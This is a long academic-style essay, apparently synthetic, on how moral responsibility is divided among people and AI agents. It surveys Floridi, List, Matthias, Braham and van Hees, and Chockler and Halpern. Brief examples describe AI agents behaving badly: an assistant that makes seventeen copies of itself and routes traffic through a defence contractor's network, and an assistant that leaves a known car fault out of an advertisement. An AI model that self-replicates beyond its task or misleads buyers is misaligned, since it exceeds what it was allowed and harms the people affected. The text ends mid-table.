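¬[(Alice intends *a* ∧ Bob intends *b* ∧ *a* and *b* cause *C*) → Alice and Bob intend *C*].

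If only intended acts deserve praise or blame, neither Alice nor Bob is morally responsible for *C*. Moral philosophers who accept that premise either overlook *C* or try to reduce it to individual wrongs.

Floridi recommends starting instead from whoever or whatever the acts affect. He illustrates this with a machine that has four states, one bad, two neutral and one good. An observer can tell that moving from a neutral state to the bad one is a change for the worse, without knowing who caused it or why. Likewise, in the car sale, an observer can establish that the buyer is worse off before asking what anybody intended.

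The criticism of traditional ethics is a little too broad, because most accounts of moral responsibility also cover harm that people should have foreseen. Ana may be to blame for not opening the garage report, even though she meant no harm. The gap is limited to harms that no contributor intended or could reasonably have foreseen.

### Responsibility for everyone by default

Floridi's procedure for dealing with a harmful distributed action has five steps:

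1. Identify the action and its outcome.
2. Identify the network of agents that caused it.
3. Hold every agent in the network equally and fully responsible by default.
4. Correct the outcome, for example through laws, codes of conduct or incentives.
5. Repeat the process until the outcome is acceptable.

The third step makes this "faultless responsibility". Floridi adapts it from strict liability in law, but applies it to every agent involved rather than to the network as a whole. An agent can avoid this responsibility by showing that it took no part in the interactions.

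Floridi compares the third step with backpropagation, the method that trains neural networks by passing information about an error back from the output to the connections that produced it. The comparison works for the direction in which responsibility travels, but not for the amounts. Training changes each connection weight *w* by −η ∂*E*/∂*w*, where *E* is the error and η sets the size of the step. A weight that had no effect on the error stays the same and the others change by different amounts, whereas Floridi assigns every agent maximum responsibility by default.

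Two Dutch court cases show how the default can vary. Dutch traffic rules let two cyclists ride side by side, but not three. In 1948 the Dutch Supreme Court held all three cyclists in a row fully responsible for breaking this rule, not just the third, because each could easily have put the situation right.

In 1931 the same court had considered a rule that let up to three boats moor side by side on the river Merwede. When a fourth boat joined three others, the court held only the fourth responsible, because it would have been much harder for the other three to put things right.

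Both decisions depended on how easily each party could have corrected the situation. A cyclist who stays in a group of three has failed to take an easy precaution, which is close to ordinary fault. The cases therefore support holding people responsible for harms they could easily have prevented, but give less support to responsibility without fault.

The same test gives sensible results in the car sale. The form's designers could easily have added a field for faults, and the assistant could have told Ana about the report. The pricing service is more like one of the three boats already at their moorings, because the make, age and mileage didn't show that the gearbox was failing. The buyer's agent could have asked about faults, but it would be odd to reduce what others owe the buyer because his own software failed to ask.

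### Objections to faultless responsibility

The obvious objection is that it is unfair to hold people responsible for something they neither intended nor could have prevented. Floridi accepts that some cases are tragic in this way. He cites the legal philosopher Tony Honoré, who argued that people can be responsible for the outcomes of their actions even when those outcomes result from bad luck. In other cases, Floridi thinks announcing the rule publicly makes it fairer. If each cyclist knows that all three will be held responsible, and knows that the others know it, they can restrain themselves and each other.

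This reply is convincing, but it changes the theory. A cyclist who knows the rule and stays in the group is at fault in the usual sense, so her responsibility is no longer faultless. In the tragic cases, an announcement would not have helped, and full blame still seems wrong. A duty to explain what happened and help repair it, like Goetze's moral entanglement, fits those cases better.

The rule could also make people too cautious. Careful cyclists might never ride in pairs, while a reckless one could join any pair and force somebody else to leave. If using a shared pasture once made a herder fully responsible for its ruin, nobody would use it. Floridi suggests several remedies:

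- Blame reckless agents separately for the risks they take.
- Reduce an agent's share when it was less able to avoid the outcome. For example, two cyclists whose bicycles are chained together, and who are on their way to a locksmith, cannot easily separate when a third joins them.
- Rely on social pressure from the more careful members.
- Protect people who take reasonable risks, as insurance does in business.

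These remedies are reasonable, but the second abandons the idea that everyone is equally responsible. That seems right for software. If the volunteer who maintains a small free program were fully responsible for every harm involving any of the thousands of agents that use it, their safest choice would be to withdraw the program.

Some agents can also leave more easily than others. A successful executive can resign in protest at an immoral policy, but a junior employee may not be able to afford to. Floridi concedes that announcing the rule does not solve this problem and says people must judge the circumstances. His default works better for deciding who has to give an explanation than for deciding who deserves blame.

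### Whether software can learn from blame

The agents in Floridi's network must meet the criteria of interaction, autonomy and adaptation that he set out with Sanders, and he thinks some software does. A pricing service that applies a fixed formula does not meet them, because it does not adapt. As with MENACE, whether a language model with fixed weights adapts depends on how one observes it, but its developer can retrain it after a harm.

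Openness to correction is enough for the fourth step of Floridi's procedure, but his reply about public announcements also assumes that agents will hold back when they expect to be responsible. A model might follow a written rule about responsibility without having any stake in the outcome. Retraining it after a harm is more like repairing it than deterring it.

The software may also no longer exist when someone discovers the harm. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a user whose assistant makes seventeen copies of itself to improve a slow home internet connection. Other models help, including some small, cheap agents that examine nearby networks. Three months later, two FBI agents explain that the user's home network has been connecting through a defence contractor's, but the small software agents are long gone.

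Arbel and colleagues nevertheless think the law could influence some AI agents directly. If an agent pursues a goal competently, a penalty that sets back the goal gives it a reason to obey the law, whether or not it is conscious. That may work for agents that run for a long time and control money. For the assistants and services in the car sale, responsibility has to fall on the people who can redesign the software.

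### Groups with beliefs and goals of their own

Each member of a group can have a good excuse that the group as a whole lacks. Neither the planning component nor the ethics component of Ana's assistant had everything needed to recognise that the advertisement was misleading, but the assistant as a whole did.

List and Pettit hold that certain organised groups, such as companies and courts, are agents in their own right, partly because of the discursive dilemma. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, extends the idea to machines. He gives three conditions for being an agent:

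- It has states that represent how things are, which play the role of beliefs.
- It has states that represent how it would like things to be, which play the role of goals.
- It can act on its surroundings on the basis of these states.

List argues that some groups really are agents because social scientists cannot explain their behaviour without assuming that they have goals. Economists, for instance, explain what a firm does by treating it as pursuing profit, much as physicists explain motion by gravity. Cooperation alone does not make a group an agent, since workers on strike act together but remain separate agents. List regards a group agent as a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of electronics.

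Being an agent does not by itself make something responsible. Besides the usual conditions of knowledge and control, List requires that an agent can make moral judgements about its choices and respond to them. Reasonable access to the relevant information is enough for knowledge, so Ana's assistant as a whole would meet that condition, even though its ethics component would not. It is less clear whether the assistant could make moral judgements and respond to them.

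Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, objects that companies differ from machines because a company's choices depend on human members who can choose freely. A machine's designers determine the beliefs and desires behind its choices, so it resembles a person who has been secretly manipulated. Courtenage allows that a machine with a loose enough design might be responsible.

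The comparison with manipulation does not fit language models very well, because their developers do not fully control the result of training. For example, one model trained on bad car-maintenance advice recommended bank robbery, which nobody who trained it had chosen. This weakens Courtenage's argument, but it does not show that List is right, because a model can be unpredictable and still not be free.

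List proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system is fit to bear responsibility or a legal representative takes full responsibility for it. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, argues that requiring moral AI is too demanding, because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check a system's quality. Having a legal representative take responsibility is the more practical option at present.

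### A test based on behaviour

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, offer a test that avoids questions about beliefs. They treat a group as one agent when they can predict what it does by assuming that it rationally pursues a goal.

Their example is a common type of learning program with two parts, an actor and a critic. The actor chooses an action *a*. The critic predicts the reward for it, *y* = *q*(*a*), and the program then receives the actual reward *r*. The actor is trained to maximize *y*, and the critic to minimize the difference between *y* and *r*.

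Suppose going left earns 2 points and going right earns 5, but the critic at first predicts 4 for left and 3 for right. The actor goes left and earns 2, so the critic lowers its prediction for left. The actor then goes right and earns 5. Neither part aims at the actual reward, but together they behave like one agent that does.

A test like this could be too easy to pass, since one can describe anything as pursuing a goal that every outcome satisfies equally. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore count something as a non-trivial agent only if its behaviour also changes with the circumstances. They mainly worry that simple AI systems might accidentally form a "super-agent" with goals that none of them has alone. The test could help detect such a super-agent, but it would not show that it deserved blame.

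### People and tools as one agent

Other philosophers assign responsibility to people together with their tools. In *Beyond the Skin Bag*, Hanson (2009) imagines two murderers, one of whom lures the victim into the street while the other runs him down with a car. Hanson agrees that only the humans were aware of what they were doing and free to do otherwise. But he argues that nobody can be responsible for a deed that did not happen, and this one happened only because of the car. He concludes that responsibility belongs to the murderers and the car together. Similarly, if two people use a rope to rescue a toddler from a well, the credit belongs to the rescuers and the rope.

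This argument would wrongly make the victim share responsibility for the murder, since it could not have happened without him either. Hanson excludes things that make little difference or are always present, such as gravity, but these exclusions don't cover the victim.

A critic could accept that the car contributed causally but deny that it shares moral responsibility. Hanson replies that when people work with software that learns, it may become impossible to separate their contributions from the software's. He also points out that a woman has more responsibility driving a car than riding a bicycle, and far more as a president who can order a nuclear attack. He attributes this to her forming a different agent with each device. A simpler explanation is that she can foresee and prevent much greater harm in some of these roles.

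*AI-Extended Moral Agency?* (Telakivi, Kokkonen et al., 2025) distinguishes two relationships between a person A and a device E. In an extended agent, written A[E], the device has no autonomy and becomes part of how the person thinks. A taxi driver who always relies on a navigation app is an example. In a collective, written A+E, the person and the device are separate agents that work together. Ana and her assistant are closer to a collective, because the assistant sold the car without her thinking through the steps.

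An AI device can also change whether its user is a moral agent in a particular area of life. Telakivi and colleagues imagine Riku, who cannot recognise other people's emotions until he wears a helmet that detects them. He then becomes responsible for how he responds to people he has upset. Reko, by contrast, uses an app to plan his days and eventually loses control of his own decisions.

Telakivi and colleagues suggest counting Riku's helmet as part of him, but treating Reko's app as an outside influence that suppresses his agency. This matches most people's intuitions, but as a general rule it could let users take credit for what a device does well and blame the device for what it does badly. They partly guard against this by asking whether the user knew the risks when choosing to use it.

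Heersmink (2016), in *Distributed Cognition and Distributed Morality*, sets a stricter limit on what counts as an agent. He argues that Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who uses a notebook as his memory, forms one agent with the notebook because it is so closely integrated into his thinking. The notebook has no agency of its own. A scientific laboratory with no central controller is not an agent on his account, because nobody's intentions direct the whole.

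List would not require a central person. A laboratory with settled procedures for choosing projects and approving results could have goals that belong to no single member. His view seems to fit large organisations better, while Heersmink's seems to fit individuals and their devices better.

### Moral roles without moral agency

Brey thinks we can take the effects of artefacts seriously without calling them agents. His structural ethics studies how whole arrangements of people and things produce good or bad outcomes, and how to improve those arrangements. He calls anything that contributes to a moral outcome or influences people's moral behaviour a "moral factor". Factors can be positive or negative, and intentional or accidental. A speed bump is an intentional positive factor in road safety, while a pothole that happens to slow drivers down is an accidental one.

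In the car sale, the form was an accidental negative factor because it had no field for faults. The ethics component was meant to be a positive factor, but its approval let the advertisement through. Brey assigns responsibility only to the humans behind such factors.

This is a practical way to improve a system, because engineers can add a field to the form without first deciding whether the assistant is an agent. It helps less in deciding how people should treat an organised system with information and plans that none of its users know about. Calling both that system and a pothole "moral factors" hides a difference that matters for predicting what the system will do.

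### Copies, teams and markets

AI systems can now involve very large numbers of agents. Arbel and colleagues cite the model Kimi K2.5, which can direct up to 100 sub-agents. According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026), about 10,000 agents found OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, in 88 hours. The approaches above give different answers about whether such groups are single agents:

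| Approach | Copies of one model serving different users | An orchestrator with sub-agents | Rival agents in a market |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | Many agents, because they do not share goals or information | One agent if the whole system has its own goals and acts on them | Many agents |
| Jørgensen and colleagues | Many, unless a shared goal predicts their behaviour | One if a shared goal predicts its behaviour | Many, unless they behave as if they had a shared goal |
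| Heersmink | Many tools, each perhaps part of its user | Part of an agent only if closely integrated with a human user | No single agent |
| Brey | Moral factors | Moral factors | Moral factors |

**Copies.** Suppose the buyer's agent and Ana's assistant were copies of the same model. They would have identical weights, but only one would have the garage report, and they would be trying to get opposite results. It would make little sense to call them one agent or to say that the buyer's copy had hidden the fault from itself.

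Copies of a model share general tendencies. If the model tends to leave faults out of advertisements, every copy may do the same, and the developer can correct all the copies at once. One can therefore treat the model as a single thing when asking who should fix the tendency, and the copies as separate when asking what happened in a particular sale.

*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction. A model might identify with a single running instance, or with something that can exist in many places at once, such as its weights, model family, goal or preferences. The paper tests whether models regard an identical deployment as themselves. Their answers might help predict whether copies will cooperate, but a court would not have to accept those answers.

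Arbel and colleagues distinguish two reasons for counting AIs. "Thin" identity links each action to a human who may have to answer for it. For this purpose, it hardly matters whether the original assistant and its seventeen copies count as one agent or eighteen, as long as someone can trace them all to the same user. "Thick" identity picks out lasting units with coherent goals, so that penalties reach the AI that misbehaved.

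To create such units, Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run. It would hold money and computing power, and its managers would need a digital certificate to act on its behalf. No A-corps exist yet, but Arbel and colleagues expect the managers to share control only with AIs that have the same goals, since they could lose their resources if they chose wrongly. The boundary of the agent would then depend on shared goals and property rather than shared code.

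An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task among sub-agents and combines their results. *Mind The Gap* (2026) reports that two European Union bodies define agentic AI by this structure of orchestrator and sub-agents, and objects that the number of agents does not determine how much agency a system has. One model that can run code and change a live database can act more independently than a group of models that only exchange messages.

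A team with an orchestrator is still the strongest case for a single agent made of many processes. It can keep a shared record of what it has found, pursue one goal and revise its plan when a sub-agent fails. An investigator could apply the behavioural test by changing the overall goal. If the sub-agents all adjust their work to fit, the goal explains the team's behaviour, but if one keeps pursuing something else, the team is less unified than it looks.

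Treating the team as one agent prevents its developer from using the division of labour as an excuse. An orchestrator could ask one sub-agent to list a car's features, another to find the going rate and a third to check that every sentence is true. Each task is harmless on its own, but the orchestrator that set them had access to the garage report.

A group can also become more unified while running, as the agents in the Hugging Face attack did when they began to exchange messages. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) predicts that closely coordinated groups will arise by design and from markets in AI services. Developers therefore cannot assume agents they launched separately will stay separate.

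Rival agents in a market usually lack a common goal, so their individual goals explain their behaviour better than a shared market goal would. Price-fixing could be an exception. Suppose two agents are selling identical cars for owners who would accept 7,000 euros, and buyers would pay up to 9,000. Rivals should undercut each other until the price is close to 7,000. If both keep asking 9,000 even though either could win a sale at 8,900, modelling them as a single agent that maximises their joint income would predict their behaviour better.

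The prices alone would not prove this, because both agents might be copying the same pricing service. An investigator could change the figure that the service sends to one of them. If that agent's price follows the new figure regardless of what the other charges, the service is the more likely explanation.

Rival agents can also do harm because they do not act as one. Thousands of them could exhaust a shared resource, such as a free public database that slows to a halt under their requests, without any group agent having planned it. An agent that held back would achieve almost nothing, since the others would carry on. Under the test from the Dutch cases, most of the responsibility would fall on whoever could easily limit the requests, such as companies that run large numbers of these agents.

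## Outcomes for which no one is responsible

When many people and programs contribute to a harm, it is tempting to conclude that nobody is responsible for it. This conclusion can mean three different things:

- **Many hands.** Somebody is responsible, but so many people contributed that it is hard to find out who.
- **Responsibility gap.** A machine caused the harm, and no human had enough knowledge or control to deserve blame.
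- **Responsibility void.** A group brought about the outcome under rules that leave no individual member responsible for it, whether or not a machine was involved.

A better investigation can solve the problem of many hands, but it can only confirm a gap or a void.

### The Therac-25 overdoses

The standard example of the problem of many hands in computing is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer patients with radiation. Over two years in the 1980s, it massively overdosed six patients, which contributed to the deaths of three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists causes including software errors, poor testing, a badly designed interface, exaggerated claims about reliability and weak follow-up of accident reports. One operator was so used to cryptic error messages, most of them unrelated to safety, that she ignored them and did not notice that the machine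 was about to overdose a patient.

Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the accidents, concluded that it was hard to blame any single person. One person's mistake might not have killed anyone without the others' mistakes. But many of the people involved could have acted differently, for instance by testing the software properly or taking the first reports seriously. It was hard to work out how much each had contributed, but the case does not support the idea that nobody was responsible.

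### Matthias's argument

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), makes the stronger claim that for some machines there is nobody to find. With an ordinary machine, he argues, the operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the user by describing what the machine will do. If someone burns down the house with a normal candle, the user is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Learning machines upset this arrangement:

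1. It is just to hold people responsible only for what they can control. They must know the relevant facts and be able to choose between alternatives.
2. The programmer of a learning machine cannot fully check or predict its behaviour, which depends partly on what it learns in use.
3. A machine that learns by trial and error while it works will inevitably make mistakes.
4. People often cannot supervise the machine, because it is too fast or has better information than they do.
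5. Society cannot do without such machines, because simpler ones cannot handle tasks like traffic control.
6. There will therefore be harms for which nobody can justly be held responsible.

One of his examples is a lift system that learns the traffic patterns in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since installation.

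The third step applies less well to most language models, since their weights usually stay fixed while people use them. The second step still applies in a different form, because developers cannot determine everything a model has learned by inspecting its weights.

An obvious objection is that someone chose to put an uncontrollable machine into use, and can be held responsible for that choice. Matthias partly accepts this, allowing in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. His main defence is the fifth step, since people can hardly be blamed for using a machine they cannot do without. This is plausible for a rover on Mars, where a radio signal takes 20 minutes to arrive. It is much less plausible for an office tower, whose owner could install ordinary lifts and accept longer waits, or for Ana, who could have sold the car herself.

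Matthias also dismisses statistical knowledge. He says that even if 97 per cent of lifts perform within 1 per cent of their best, this does not rule out errors and so does not help to settle who is responsible. That seems wrong, because a manufacturer who knows the failure rate can decide whether it is acceptable, warn customers and set money aside for compensation. It knows enough to be responsible for the risk, even though it cannot know which executive will miss a meeting.

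### Whether gaps are rare or harmless

In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs (2022) defines a responsibility gap as a case in which a system's autonomy makes it unjust to blame anyone for what the system did. He then imagines an engineer who sends out an autonomous vehicle without trying to identify the risks, and the vehicle injures bystanders. She could not have predicted exactly what it would do, but she is to blame because she was careless.

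Responsibility gaps can therefore arise only when everyone involved took reasonable care and meant no harm. Königs challenges those who believe in gaps to say what careful conduct would be blameless with an autonomous machine but blameworthy with an ordinary one. Without an answer, a supposed gap looks much like an accident. Matthias himself says that if a remotely controlled rover falls into a hole during a sandstorm, nobody is to blame and society bears the cost.

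One possible difference is that an autonomous machine can do things we would blame a person for doing. Suppose Ana had read the garage report and told her assistant to disclose the fault, and its developers had tested it thoroughly, but it still left the fault out. We would call a human broker who did this dishonest, which we would never say of a failed brake. Königs objects that a similar definition, by Johannes Himmelreich, leaves out details that determine whether a human would be responsible. Those details are easy to supply in Ana's case, so gaps of this kind seem possible. But they arise only when everyone has been careful, and not everyone was in the original sale.

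Königs also argues that any gaps that occur are not very worrying. He rejects the concerns that they would encourage harmful behaviour or make autonomous weapons violate the ethics of war. He separates blame from a moral duty to pay for damage. A rule that made developers pay would give them a reason to be careful even if nobody deserved blame.

Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that a harmless responsibility gap makes no sense, because a gap is by definition something that ought to concern us. This disagreement is largely about words, since Königs says he would deny that gaps exist if the definition required a problematic absence of responsibility. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the concept is defective and proposes replacing it with two more precise ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

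### Four kinds of gap

Blame is only one of the things that can be missing. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish four kinds of gap:

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person who deserves blame for the harm | An automated car has an avoidable crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
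| Moral accountability | People who can explain their reasons and actions to others | A doctor cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis |
| Public accountability | Public officials who can explain their actions to the public | A government bases decisions on a private company's AI system, which is hard to scrutinise |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise their duty to prevent harm, and are able and motivated to fulfil it | Engineers or managers look only at an AI system's technical benefits |

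Matthias's argument concerns culpability. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that bureaucracies and companies produced gaps in culpability long before machines could learn, although AI makes them worse by adding technical opacity.

The distinction limits Königs's reassurance. Compensation may adequately replace blame, but it does not give a patient an explanation of why a program diagnosed cancer. A gap in active responsibility can even make somebody culpable later. If the designers of Ana's advertisement form never considered that sellers might hide faults, that omission is a reason to blame them.

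### Voids and fragmented responsibility

Responsibility can also be absent when there is no machine and everyone understands the situation. Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation* (2018), hold a person responsible for a feature of an outcome if three conditions are met:

- The person can act intentionally and tell right from wrong.
- The person's action was a cause, meaning a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for that feature.
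- The person had an alternative that was less likely to contribute to it.

Suppose two friends arrange to meet but forget to say where. There are two equally likely places, and each friend goes to a different one. Neither had a better option, so neither is responsible for their failure to meet, which makes it a void.

Responsibility can also be fragmented, which means that different people are responsible for different features of the same outcome. Braham and van Hees imagine an economics department choosing between Ben, Alice and Charlie. Ben and Alice work on social choice theory, and Charlie is an econometrician. The vote is a three-way tie, which the chair breaks in favour of Ben:

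| Committee member | Responsible for hiring a social choice theorist? | Responsible for hiring a man? |
|---|---|---|
| The chair, who voted for Ben | Yes | Yes |
| A member who voted for Alice | Yes, because a vote for Charlie would have made this less likely | No |
| A member who voted for Charlie | No | Yes, because a vote for Alice would have made this less likely |

All of them helped to cause the tie that led to Ben's appointment, but only the chair is responsible for every feature of it.

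Braham and van Hees proved that a decision procedure can guarantee that there will be neither voids nor fragmentation only if it has a dictator, a person who can force any possible outcome whatever the others do. Under any procedure without a dictator, some combination of choices and beliefs produces one of these problems, but the theorem does not imply that every shared decision has one of them.

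They would accept fragmentation over dictatorship or a void. Dictatorship concentrates power, and a void could let managers escape responsibility for a disaster such as the sinking of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*. Fragmentation has drawbacks too, since people can argue endlessly about whose part was worse, and members with equal influence can end up with unequal responsibility. But it often accurately describes what happened. In the car sale, it seems right that the form's designers should answer for the missing field and Ana for not reading the report.

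The theorem depends on what counts as an alternative. In one earlier example, three components each found a different fault with an advertisement, but every condition passed by two votes to one, so the assistant published it. The philosopher Philip Pettit sees a responsibility void in the human version of this case, because every member opposed the result. Braham and van Hees disagree, because a member could have prevented the result by voting strategically, against their own view of the separate conditions. That answer does not suit software checkers, which designers build to report what they find, so responsibility would have to fall on the people who chose the voting rule.

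### Changing the order of decisions

Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, use a stricter test. They hold an agent responsible only if it could have guaranteed that the bad outcome would not happen, whatever the others did. (They call the absence of any such agent a responsibility gap, but it is a void in the sense used here.)

In their example, a dance team must send a woman and a man in the same colour to an opening ceremony. Ann, Bob and Charles choose their costumes separately and arrive in red, white and blue, so the judges disqualify them. Nobody could have guaranteed a match. If Ann had chosen last, knowing what the men had picked, she could have matched one of them, so she alone would have been responsible for a failure. If she had chosen first, either man could have matched her, so both would have been responsible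 for a failure and could have blamed each other. Jiang and Naumov call this diffusion of responsibility.

Changing the order does not always help. In many American states, a condemned prisoner can receive clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. Suppose the board decides first and refuses clemency to a prisoner who turns out to be innocent. The board could not have guaranteed the prisoner's survival, because the governor might also have refused. The governor could not overrule the board. On the strict test, neither is responsible for the execution.

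In a second paper, Jiang and Naumov use higher-order responsibility to handle such cases. An agent has second-order responsibility if it could have guaranteed that somebody would be responsible for any bad outcome. The board has this responsibility because its support would have given the governor the power to save the prisoner. An everyday example is a conference paper that nobody reviews. If the chair assigned a reviewer, that reviewer is responsible for the missing review. Otherwise, the chair is responsible for the lack of a responsible reviewer.

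The idea extends to third and higher orders. Jiang and Naumov proved that if *n* agents each act once, in a fixed order and knowing all earlier choices, and a good outcome is possible, then at least one of them is responsible, at some order up to *n*, for any bad outcome. Responsibility therefore falls on at least one individual, not just on the group as a whole.

Higher-order responsibility does not always identify the degree of fault well. Suppose three factories decide in turn whether to dump waste into a river, and each has enough to kill all the fish. If the first factory dumps its waste, it has only third-order responsibility, because it could not have stopped the other two from doing the same, even though its waste alone was enough to kill the fish. Braham and van Hees would hold it directly responsible, since it caused the deaths and could have avoided causing them. Some of the voids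 that higher-order responsibility is meant to fill therefore come from the strict test itself and would not arise under a different one.

Checking a large system for voids is also hard, though a designer can check a small one by hand. Thirty agents with two options each can act in more than a billion combinations. Jiang and Naumov showed that the problem belongs to a class that no known method solves quickly in every case, and that it gets harder with each further order of responsibility.

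### The Accountability Horizon

*The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) argues that sufficiently autonomous AI agents make it impossible to assign responsibility properly. It models a network of people and AI agents who influence one another. Its theorem concerns loops that contain at least one person and one AI agent. In a hospital, for example, a diagnostic program might inform a treatment program, which advises a doctor, whose updates go back to the diagnostic program.

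They measure two kinds of autonomy on a scale from 0 to 1. Executive autonomy is how far an agent acts outside what its human supervisor would approve. Epistemic autonomy is how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. Multiplying the two gives the agent's compound autonomy, and *A* is the lowest value among the AI agents in such loops. An acceptable division of responsibility must meet four conditions:

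1. **Attributability.** Only agents that causally affected the outcome have a share.
2. **Foreseeability.** No agent's share is larger than the probability with which it could foresee the outcome.
3. **Non-vacuity.** At least one agent's share reaches some minimum.
4. **Completeness.** The shares add up to 1.

Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that some outcomes arise only from the loop as a whole, and that nobody in it can foresee these with a probability above 1 − *A*. If the smallest loop has *n* members, their shares can then add up to at most *n*(1 − *A*). This is less than 1, and so breaks the completeness condition, whenever

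*A* > 1 − 1/*n*.

The threshold is 0.5 for a loop of two, about 0.667 for a loop of three and 0.9 for a loop of ten. In three of their invented examples, the smallest loop has three members:

| System | *A* | Most responsibility that can be assigned | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 0.175 | 2.475 | Below the threshold |
| Financial trading | 0.621 | 1.137 | Just below the threshold |
| Trading with more autonomous agents | 0.700 | 0.900 | A tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody |

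They conclude that audits cannot solve the problem unless autonomy falls, and that systems without mixed loops never have it.

A critic could reject the foreseeability condition. Suppose a driver speeds through a red light with a one in ten chance of hitting someone, and hits a pedestrian. The driver alone caused the injury, so completeness requires the driver's share of responsibility to be 1, but foreseeability allows at most 0.1. The conditions conflict even without a loop or an AI, which also contradicts the claim that systems without loops are safe. The foreseeability condition limits a person's share of responsibility to the probability of the harm, but these are different quantities.

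The limit of 1 − *A* is doubtful too. If a trading loop loses money on 95 days out of 100, everyone in it can foresee a loss with 95 per cent probability, however little they know about the agents' reasoning. If *A* were 0.95, the formula would limit that probability to 5 per cent. Tibebu and Shemtaga, like Matthias, underestimate what people can learn from statistics.

The formula also implies that larger loops are easier to hold to account. At an autonomy of 0.7, three members can carry only 0.9 of the responsibility, but four can carry 1.2. Adding another person who understands just as little would apparently remove the shortfall, but the Therac-25 case suggests the opposite.

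Completeness can also be challenged. Courts sometimes hold each of several defendants liable for the whole of a harm, and under Floridi's faultless responsibility, every agent in a network is responsible in a similar way. Neither approach requires the shares to add up to 1. Tibebu and Shemtaga consider a weaker condition that lets some responsibility go unassigned, and show that it only raises the threshold. If the shares need only add up to 0.9, the threshold for a loop of three rises to 0.7.

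They accept that the impossibility disappears if attributability requires only that the group as a whole caused the outcome. A simpler way to avoid it is to include the company that decided to set the loop running. The theorem leaves that company out because it treats everyone outside the loop as having no effect on the outcome. As with Matthias's lifts, that decision is often the best place to look for responsibility.

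### From theorems to institutions

The theorem shows that, on Braham and van Hees's account of responsibility, no committee rules can prevent both voids and fragmentation without a dictator. A company that accepts this account can stop looking for such rules and decide which problem it would rather have. The theorem cannot be used to predict how often either problem will occur, because that depends on what the members believe and whether they talk to each other, as the two friends could have done by phone to avoid their void.

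Institutions can also change the rules that are fixed in a model. If a state let its governor grant clemency without the board's support, the governor could always prevent an execution and would be responsible for failing to do so.

Applying the Accountability Horizon to a real hospital would require measurements that nobody has yet made, such as how independent a program's beliefs are of a doctor's. Tibebu and Shemtaga tested their formulas on 3,000 randomly generated systems, which they say checks that the model is consistent with itself, not that it describes real organisations. Even a hospital above the threshold could owe an injured patient an explanation and full compensation, since neither depends on dividing the blame into shares that add up to 1.

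## Measuring each component's share of responsibility

Some decisions depend on how much each contributor was responsible for a harm. Companies that are jointly liable have to divide the damages, and engineers with limited time have to choose which component to repair first. The usual starting point is a counterfactual test, under which a component caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened had that component acted differently.

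### When either cause would have been enough

Suppose Ana's assistant has a planner and two checkers. The planner writes a misleading advertisement, and the system publishes it if either checker approves it. Both do. Under the test, the planner is a cause of the harm, because an honest advertisement would have misled nobody. Neither checker is a cause, because if only one had blocked the advertisement, the other's approval would still have put it online. Yet the advertisement could not have appeared unless at least one of them approved it.

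Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, repair the test by allowing other facts to change first. The first checker counts as a cause because its verdict would have been decisive if the second had blocked the advertisement. They also measure how far each cause was from being decisive. If *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed to make a component decisive, its degree of responsibility is

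1 / (*k* + 1).

A component that is not a cause has a degree of responsibility of 0. The planner was already decisive, so its degree is 1. Each checker becomes decisive only after one other change, so each has a degree of 1/2.

They illustrate the measure with an election. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch sides before any single vote mattered, so each voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. If the result is 6 to 5, each of the six winning voters has a degree of 1. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) reports that the measure matches, at least qualitatively, how people allocate responsibility.

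The repaired test needs limits, or it would count too many things as causes. In one example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Suzy's throw is a cause, because whether the bottle broke would have depended on it if Billy had not thrown. Billy's throw is not, because Chockler and Halpern's definition takes into account intermediate facts, such as his rock never hitting the bottle. Likewise, if the system publishes an advertisement as soon as one approval arrives, a slower checker that approves it afterwards has a degree of responsibility of 0.

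Suzy's own degree of responsibility depends on the model. It is 1 if the model allows for Billy throwing and missing, but 1/2 if it excludes that because his aim is perfect. An investigator who reports a degree of responsibility therefore also has to report the model used to calculate it.

### The Shapley value

The degrees for the planner and the two checkers add up to 2, so they do not divide a fixed total. Researchers who want such a division mostly use the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games. Let *N* be the set of all *n* components. For any group *S* of them, let *v*(*S*) be 1 if the harm would happen when the members of *S* act as they did and all the others act properly, and 0 if it would not. The share of component *i* is

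φ<sub>*i*</sub> = Σ<sub>*S* ⊆ *N*∖{*i*}</sub> [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)].

The formula is easier to understand as a story. Everyone starts out acting properly, and then the components switch to what they actually did, one at a time and in random order. A component's share is the probability that its switch is the one that brings about the harm. Three components can switch in six orders:

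| Order of switching | Component that completes the harm |
|---|---|
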